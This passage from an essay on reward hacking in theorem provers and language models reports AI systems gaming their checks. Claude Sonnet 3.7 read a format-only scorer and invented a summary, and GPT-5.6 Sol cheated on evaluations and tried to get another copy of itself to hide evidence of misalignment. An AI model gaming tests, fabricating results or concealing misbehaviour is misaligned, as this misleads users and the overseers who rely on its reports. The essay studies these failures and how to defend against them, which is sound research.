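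This result means that calling a proxy hackable is a very weak claim. It requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, not that training would ever lead from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for that reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a rival definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what worries developers. It considers only proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. A prover that derives everything from a contradiction maximises the number of accepted proofs but produces no valid ones, so this case meets the definition if the untrained prover could prove anything properly. The LongCat counts don't show whether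 that run meets it, because they include no comparable figure for the model before it began to cheat.

Leaving details out of a measure is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, but rewarding only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that the omitted details together should matter less than any single detail that remains. A count of accepted proofs breaks this rule badly because it omits whether the proofs are valid.

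### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. A proxy that measures the goal imperfectly contains some noise, and selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the proxy is the goal X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The expected gain on the goal is then the gain on the proxy multiplied by

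Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in proxy scores, a prover that scores 20 points above average on the proxy has an expected goal score 15 points above average. The proxy score overstates the prover's lead, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected goal score.

Misstated theorems often add noise to benchmark scores. When a few statements are unintentionally easy, every prover's score depends partly on luck with those statements, and picking the best of many provers partly selects for that luck. The same selection effect occurs when people single out the open problems that a prover has settled. Those problems were easier than they looked, either because the mathematics was easier or because the statement was wrong.

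In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this change can be sharp, with little or no warning. A contradiction in the axioms fits this variant best. An ordinary search rarely combines the contradictory facts, so nearly all accepted proofs are valid. A learner that promotes those facts moves the search to sets of axioms where acceptance is unrelated to validity. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain this failure, because with such noise the expected goal score never falls as the proxy score rises. Noise with a different distribution might explain it.

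As Gao and colleagues use the term, causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Short proofs, for example, may come from understanding a problem well. The LongCat system's preference for short training examples cannot create that understanding, and it also favours short cheats.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could be an example if it was meant to fool two checkers. DeepSeek's prover exploited a flaw in Lean's warnings but showed no sign of such a purpose, and extremal Goodhart describes that case well enough. The classification of a checker bug therefore depends on how the system came to exploit it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy defines the adversarial variant in terms of agents but the regressional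 and extremal ones in terms of statistics. The categories can therefore overlap. A model that seeks out bugs may be adversarial and may also push its checker into an extreme region.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Chatbots have no kernel to check their answers. Their developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot against its scores. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

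One method of optimisation was best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gain in the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and tested it with n up to 60,000, so the fit was a real prediction. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart and warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies.

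Later work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Data help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that they tested, raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on M fitted well, although log M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected among answers that a fixed model had already written and did not train a policy, so the result has yet to face a full training run.

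A contradiction seems at first to behave differently from a flawed learned reward model. Moderate optimisation against a reward model produces better answers, and a developer who stops in time keeps the gain. Once a prover can reach a contradiction from any goal, every further success it gains that way is worthless. The remedies also differ. More data gradually improve a reward model, but adding valid proofs does not remove a contradiction, while deleting one false axiom may remove it completely.

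But much of this contrast comes from how many problems the contradiction can prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw can prove all 200 integer problems in a set of 1,000 and no others. The guide still keeps getting better at the other subjects.

| Stage of training | Valid proofs, other subjects | Valid proofs, integers | Spurious proofs, integers | Accepted in total | Valid in total |
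|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Flaw discovered | 320 | 80 | 20 | 420 | 400 |
| Flaw dominant | 350 | 0 | 200 | 550 | 350 |
| End | 370 | 0 | 200 | 570 | 370 |

The number of accepted proofs rises throughout. The number of valid proofs rises, falls and partly recovers, because the flaw can eliminate only the 80 valid proofs about integers. If a library had many narrow flaws and the guide found them one after another, the small losses could add up to a curve much like the one for reward models. The number of valid proofs within each subject would still collapse suddenly, but this would not be visible in the total.

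Proxies outside logic can also collapse suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments, with both learned and hand-written rewards, in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward abruptly fell. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a theoretical analysis that applies whether a proxy is learned or formal. It distinguishes a *weak* law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. Which law holds depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount, and long-tailed errors make the strong law more likely to hold. A contradiction is roughly this kind of error, because most guides gain few or no false successes from it, while a guide that has learned to use it gains one on every problem.

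Ordinary checking programs have narrower flaws, and optimisation finds those quickly too. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic answers, computer code and JSON tool calls (structured requests to other software). One accepted an arithmetic answer if the right number came first, even when the stated final answer was wrong. A simple search over answer templates, given only the buggy checker's verdicts, reached an average reward of 0.967 on the arithmetic tasks, but a strict checker accepted 15.4 per cent of its answers. When the same search was trained on the strict checker, that figure was 76.2 per cent. In 94 of 100 trials, two queries were enough to find an exploit in the arithmetic checker. The tests were small and used planted bugs and a fixed set of templates, so although they show how easily feedback can lead to a flaw, they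 do not measure how common such flaws are in practice.

Flaws still differ in how much they weaken the evidence from an accepted proof. If a narrow flaw affects only integers, an accepted proof about lists is still evidence for the theorem. But if the axioms contradict one another and a prover can use the contradiction on any goal, its success is no evidence for the theorem, because it could also have proved the negation.

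### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

A learning system had exploited its own scoring long before 2007. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb (heuristics) for making discoveries and scored each one by what it had helped to discover. One new heuristic's score soon approached the maximum. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

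Eurisko and MaLARea both credited something useless with successes and then relied on it more. Eurisko's heuristic falsified the record of what had contributed, whereas MaLARea correctly credited contradictory axioms that its proofs had used, though those proofs were worthless. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *reward tampering* for interference with the objective or the signal that represents it, which describes Eurisko better than MaLARea. Lenat eventually remedied the problem in Eurisko with a small body of protected code that the heuristics could not modify. The LongCat team similarly had to stop its prover from rewriting the text around a theorem.

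### Was the 2007 case reward hacking?

There are good reasons not to call this reward hacking. MaLARea had no reward signal, only a classifier that would have worked the same way on a fixed collection of old proofs. It also had no model of what its designers wanted, so it could not tell an exploit from a discovery, and its answers were correct given the axioms it received. On this view, a good program exposed an error in its data, much as provers expose contradictions in the ontology SUMO. Krakovna and colleagues allow for this view when they say that, to someone who is only developing learning algorithms, a system that finds a loophole is a sign that the algorithm works.

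It can be argued that MaLARea was optimising a proxy, because its own successes kept adding to its collection of proofs. This loop selects for whatever gets proofs accepted, whether or not the program contains an explicit reward. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising a proxy" to mean any search that produces a sequence of policies and tends towards higher proxy scores. One of their examples is a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. It was designed by artificial evolution, which, like MaLARea, has no model of an engineer's intentions.

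The comparison with SUMO also fails because a prover that finds a contradiction in SUMO does not become more likely to use it on the next problem. MaLARea did become more likely to reuse a contradiction it had found, and it reached the contradiction even in problems where an ordinary search would have missed it. If the rule for accepting proofs had been changed to keep only those that Isabelle's kernel could confirm, the same classifier would not have learned to promote the contradictory axioms.

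A further dispute concerns where the flaw lay. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which language models learned to exploit loopholes planted in their training environments. In some, a model found an exploit by chance, was rewarded for it and then used the exploit more and more. The article distinguishes this from standard reward hacking because it can happen even when the reward is correctly specified. By that distinction, the 2007 case would not count as reward hacking, since "a proof exists" is a sensible measure of success when the axioms are right. But if the environment is part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues hold, the distinction is mostly about which component needs fixing.

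The 2007 case is specification gaming by any of these accounts. It is reasonable to call it reward hacking if the term includes selection by recorded success, as in the definition by Skalse and colleagues. The term is misleading if readers take it to imply reinforcement learning or an intention to cheat.

### Language models that game their tasks

Language models face a much wider range of specifications than theorem provers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In a sales setting, the model can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a customer service setting, it can withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers. In two programming settings, one test requires a wrong answer,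 so code that passes every test cannot be a correct solution. This resembles asking a prover for a theorem that does not follow from its axioms.

Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking does not describe current ones. A more lasting result comes from four pairs of models, in which developers made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the specification more in every pair, with a relative increase of 32 to 170 per cent. The rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

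The study does not show why. The models may have learned to exploit faulty tests during training and continued to do so in the study, or reasoning itself may make exploits easier to find. Part of the increase reflects ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Raising the reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three.

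In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make the estimate unreliable, because the result depends on how one scores the cheating attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

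| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The last row is roughly the uncorrected proxy, but the first is not an exact measure of the goal, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Similarly, Graph2Tac might have been able to find valid proofs of the theorems it proved with a false axiom. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it believes from other evidence that the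 model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals.

### Do models recognise an exploit as unintended?

MaLARea had to find a contradiction by chance before it could learn to use one, whereas a language model can read the program that will score it. In one setting studied by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, opened the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The transcript shows that the model had information about what the scorer would accept, but it is weaker evidence that the model recognised that its user would object to the invention.

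Instructions are a better test, because they tell the model what its user does not want. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues described the exploit and told models not to use it, the rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. In the sales setting it fell almost to zero. The models could therefore connect the description with the behaviour, which MaLARea could not do. In the programming settings the drop was smaller, and some models still passed the faulty test after being explicitly told not to write code that special-cases the tests. That does not prove that they understood their code as a violation, since models also fail to follow instructions for ordinary reasons.

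Some models also game less when they have an honest alternative. Across the three settings with an impossible task, offering one sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models' rates stayed the same or rose slightly. It worked best for the impossible summary, where the rate fell to 7 per cent for Grok and was below 3 per cent for the others. In the logic tests, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 likewise usually reported failure when they could not prove what the researchers had asked for. Unlike MaLARea, these models could admit failure instead of using an exploit, so their choice reveals something about their training.

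Concealment would be stronger evidence that a system recognises its behaviour as unacceptable, because it would otherwise have little reason to hide it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed a tendency to conceal misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. The report does not say that the model concealed the exploits behind the time-horizon figures, so the link to specification gaming is indirect. METR found it reassuring that these tendencies were visible enough to detect, but added that if future models show far fewer of them, they may have learned to avoid detection.

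## Can a checked proof be a reward that cannot be gamed?

Confident prose can persuade a human grader or a language model judge, but it has no effect on a proof checker, which only applies fixed rules to each step. For this reason, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, distinguish mathematics and code from other subjects in which developers train models by reinforcement learning. They write that the program that checks answers in mathematics and code is exact. In other subjects, the reward comes from a proxy, and nobody has measured how far it is from the goal.

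In its strongest form, the argument is that a system trained on an exact checker can raise its reward only by proving more theorems. Its proofs may be long, ugly and impossible for a person to follow, but that does no harm because the checker can still verify them. More optimisation then produces more mathematics, without the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models.

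The claim is doubtful even for code. Arunkumar and colleagues themselves cite Rajan's finding that 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, accept an incorrect solution. For proofs, the claim depends on four premises, one for each place where a flaw can make a reported proof worthless.

1. The axioms are consistent.
2. The formal statement says what its author meant.
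3. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. The harness records a success only when the checker has established the assigned statement.

The first premise, that the axioms are consistent, is enough to ensure that many theorems are true, even though consistent axioms can be false. Suppose consistent axioms that include ordinary arithmetic prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation would prove this from the same axioms. The axioms would then be inconsistent, so the conjecture must be true. The same reasoning applies to any claim that a single checkable counterexample would refute.

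### Asking for a contradiction

The direct test of the first premise is to give a prover the axioms and ask it to derive False. The change *added refute mode to Sledgehammer to find 'counterexamples'* (blanchet, 2023) built a version of this test into Isabelle's Sledgehammer. The new mode treats the user's goal as an extra fact and asks provers to derive False. If a prover finds a proof that uses the user's goal, Sledgehammer reports that the goal is inconsistent with the other facts used, which probably means that the user has stated something unprovable. If the proof doesn't use the goal, Sledgehammer reports that the facts themselves are inconsistent.

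The manual's example of a bad goal is the claim that pairing off the elements of two lists gives a list as long as the first. This is false when the second list is shorter, and the prover Vampire refutes it using four facts from the library. According to the manual, contradictions that don't involve the goal can arise when someone has used an axiom or left a lemma unproved with "sorry".

By default, Sledgehammer looks for proofs and contradictions at the same time but gives most of its effort to proofs. Of the seven configurations blanchet lists for the solver CVC4, one looks for contradictions, using up to 256 facts. As in an ordinary search, the filter may leave out one of the contradictory facts. Sledgehammer replays ordinary proofs in Isabelle's kernel but not these results, so a report of inconsistency is only a warning.

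In 2007, an ordinary prover would have missed the contradiction in some of MaLARea's problems, and this test might have missed it too. Developers could improve the test by setting False as the goal after each round of training and letting the trained guide choose the axioms. False contains no symbols, so a learner based on counting would rank axioms mainly by how often they had appeared in earlier proofs. Once proofs usually rely on a contradiction, its axioms are at the top of that ranking, and the prover should find the contradiction quickly.

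A search that finds no contradiction in a library is evidence that the library is consistent, and the evidence is stronger if the search would catch most contradictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we initially put the chance of a contradiction at 10 per cent, and that the search would find nine out of ten contradictions. Finding none then lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the search would find only three out of ten, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting contradictions in a copy of the library, but they would tend to plant the kinds they already know.

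No amount of searching brings the chance to zero, because nothing limits how long the shortest derivation of a contradiction might be.

A proof also cannot settle for good whether the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list. Since we can represent proofs as numbers, "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from these axioms" is itself a statement of arithmetic. Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove this statement if they are consistent, so axioms that did prove it would be inconsistent. Stronger axioms may prove it, but then we have to trust those, and the theorem applies to them as well.

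This limit matters less for learned provers than one might expect, because the contradictions they have exploited came from translations, placeholders and axioms that a model wrote, not from the foundations of mathematics. A harness can block most of these by accepting only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Anyone who relies on an accepted proof takes the same risk as nearly every other Lean user.

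### Testing a statement before training on it

Even with consistent axioms, the hypotheses of a single theorem may conflict. The same test can detect this, with a prover trying to prove False from the theorem's hypotheses. If it succeeds, nothing satisfies the hypotheses and the theorem is vacuous. DeepSeek-Prover used a filter of this kind in 2024 on competition problems that a language model had translated into Lean. The filter would easily reject the faulty CombiBench theorem, whose hypotheses require a word not to have period 0 when every word does.

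The filter can also reject good theorems. One way to state that √2 is irrational is "if p and q are positive whole numbers and p² = 2q², then False". These hypotheses conflict, which is exactly what the theorem states. The filter therefore has to exempt theorems that end in False, although some of those may have hypotheses that conflict by mistake.

The filter catches only the vacuous theorems that its prover can detect, and training is meant to produce a stronger prover. The trained system may therefore exploit a vacuous theorem that the filter missed. Developers could rerun the filter with each new version of the prover. Whenever a proof succeeds, they could also check whether nearly the same proof works with False as the conclusion.

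*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to run such tests themselves. The models translate a problem from English into constraints for Z3, a solver that tries to determine whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. To find out whether a claim follows from some premises, they can run Z3 on the premises with the claim, and then on the premises with its negation.

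| Premises and claim | Premises and negated claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model | No model | The claim follows |
| No model | Has a model | The premises rule the claim out |
| Has a model | Has a model | The premises leave the question open |
| No model | No model | The premises contradict one another |

The last conclusion holds because any model of the premises makes the claim either true or false, so it would also be a model in one of the two tests. A refutation prover runs only the test with the negated claim, and a result of "no model" in that test fits both the first and the last row. MaLARea was in this position in 2007.

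In one published transcript, the trained model was given a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. It found that the premises were inconsistent with both the claim and its negation, tested the premises alone, found that they were inconsistent too, and answered that they contradicted themselves. In the other, it had to decide whether an animal called Rockie was a turtle, and it added its own assumption that certain kinds of animal do not overlap. When both the claim and its negation proved inconsistent with the encoded premises, it flagged the assumption as a possible cause, removed it, and correctly answered that the premises left the question open. The untrained model had made similar assumptions and given the wrong answer.

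Ganguly and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate a skill, and they don't report how often the models behave this way. The test also cannot expose an invented premise that is consistent with the rest. DeepSeek-R1's convenient reading of the premise about the Olympics, for example, would have passed.

Another, perhaps more important, difference from MaLARea's training is that Ganguly and colleagues trained their smaller models only on attempts that reached the answer in the dataset's key and included a working, non-trivial Z3 program. A larger model produced these attempts, trying each problem several times. This filter would have rejected an attempt that used a contradiction to "prove" a wrong answer, much as reconstruction rejects a proof that relies on a faulty translation. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy on 7,254 problems from 85.6 to 97.0 per cent, and the share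 it solved in all four attempts from 64.1 to 91.7 per cent.

The requirement that the program be non-trivial and related to the problem seems to have contributed little to accuracy. When Ganguly and colleagues dropped it in a test on five hard benchmarks, accuracy after the first stage of training was 58.3 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent when they kept it. Training on the final answers alone gave 40.7 per cent. But these figures measure only correct answers, and a model can answer correctly even when the program it writes for Z3 is meaningless.

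Ganguly and colleagues judged whether a program was related to the problem by counting how many of the problem's words appeared in it, including in comments. A model could raise this score by listing the words in a comment. When they recomputed the scores without comments, the trained models still did better than the untrained ones. They also point out that the score was used only to filter training examples, never as part of a reward. However, filtering training examples also selects behaviour, and it was the only selection MaLARea used.

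They accept that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves meaning. Most problems have no reference translation, and even when one exists, no program can decide in every case whether two first-order formulas are equivalent.

### Attacking the harness before the model does

The best available tests of the third premise are independent kernels and deliberate searches for bugs, though the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two kernels. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails, is a good way to test the fourth premise.

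Ray proposes testing checkers before any training starts. His program takes tasks with known answers, changes the right answers into wrong ones that imitate common mistakes, and gives each wrong answer to a loose checker and a strict one. When the loose checker accepts an answer that the strict one rejects, the developer has probably found a flaw that a model would learn to exploit during training. The loose checkers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 per cent of the wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

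Ray also added the strict checks one at a time to see what each contributed. For tool calls, the loose checker looked only for the required fields.

| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the call itself | 0 |

Every check was necessary to reach zero. In arithmetic, by contrast, requiring a clearly marked final answer removed 72 of the 100 errors, and a further check for contradictory answers removed none.

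He also tried existing software. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared somewhere in the text without a proper final answer. A stricter program accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the test, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, for tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong ones, but it had failed to read any of them.

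Ray acknowledges that the zeros apply only to the cases he generated. He wrote the strict checkers and the program that produced the wrong answers, so both reflect the same list of likely mistakes.

A Lean harness would be easier to fuzz in one respect. Developers would not have to label each answer as right or wrong, as Ray did, because any accepted proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1 would reveal a flaw. They could take the nine kinds of cheat from the LongCat run, the `apply?` trick, and the placeholder axioms, and submit thousands of variations as proofs of false statements. The same statements could then go into the training set as traps. These tests would not expose a harness that accepts the wrong theorem only in special cases, or a cheat unlike any on the list.

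### Predicting the damage

A fuzzer can find a flaw without showing how much harm the flaw would do in training. Arunkumar and colleagues studied this harm in a setting where they could compute the true score of every answer. They used sets of rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

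The model's task was to explain why the rules allowed or blocked a request. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the values of the other features, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that belong to some such reason, and recall, the share of a reason that the explanation covers. One model cited eight features when only three mattered, so its precision was 3/8, its recall was 1, and its score was 0.55. A checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision gave the explanation full marks, because citing more features never lowers the score under that rule.

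Before training, the researchers audited each checker with explanations they had written to be good or bad in known ways. The *selection error* is how often the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The *gap* is how far its scores exceed the true scores on average, and they call a checker with a positive gap optimistic. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each checker for 150 steps. The model's true score at the start was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

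| What the checker rewarded | Selection error | Gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing enough features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| The true score, misreading 15% of citations | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
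| The true score, with a language model finding the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training on the true score worked, which supports the argument for exact rewards in the one case where all its premises hold. Training with the two checkers that did not measure precision led the model to pad its explanations. The checker that scored only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

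Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic checkers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of error, after adjusting for the share of training steps that changed the model. Without that adjustment, the difference largely disappears. The optimistic and pessimistic checkers with selection errors of about 0.2 all ended between 0.18 and 0.23 below the average for the true score. It is safer to conclude that the audit identified the harmful checkers than that optimistic errors are much worse.

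The size of the damage did not replicate either. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the checker that rewarded citing enough features did harm every time, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

For theorem proving, the main lesson is that an audit has to include examples of the exploits it is meant to catch. One of the six kinds of test explanation cited every feature, which is close to what the model later learned to do. Without it, the audit would have made the two checkers vulnerable to padding look much better. Similarly, a Lean harness that ignored hidden gaps would have passed any audit that did not include a proof with such a gap. Arunkumar and colleagues could foresee the exploit because their world was small enough to list completely, but nobody can list all the proofs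 that a language model might write.

### Do repairs keep up with stronger provers?

One view is that each repair narrows the gap between accepted and valid proofs until little is left. The other is that stronger provers will find new flaws as fast as people fix the old ones.

The best evidence for the first view is that some repairs remove a whole class of flaws. Sound type encodings made contradictions like that of 2007 impossible, apart from errors in the program itself. A list of approved axioms similarly rules out placeholders. Kernels are small compared with the systems around them and change slowly, so a repair tends to last.

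On the other side, LongCat's prover apparently kept cheating after its developers fixed the reward. Ray found that once his program could build on its own successes, every case it produced was an exploit after a single round. The March 2026 search of Lean's kernel missed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof.

The recent run of kernel bugs fits both views, although it seems to favour the second. The Collatz bug was old, so stronger models may be using up a stock of old errors faster than people did. If so, each new bug should take more effort to find than the last, and few should come from recently written code. If the second view is right, neither will happen. Counting bugs cannot settle this unless someone also records how much searching each one took.

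For formal statements, the second view is stronger. Fixing a kernel bug protects every later proof, but fixing a flawed statement protects only the proofs of that statement, and training constantly needs new statements. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred translated problems is vacuous and a filter catches nine out of ten of these. A million translated problems would still leave 1,000 vacuous ones in the training set, and ten million would leave 10,000.

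The flaws that a prover could exploit throughout a training run are mostly false axioms, kernel bugs and gaps in the harness, and planting false statements in the training set can expose them. A well-tested checker is therefore much harder to game than a learned judge. It could still be gamed, however, and someone still needs to read the statement when a single proof is supposed to settle an open problem.
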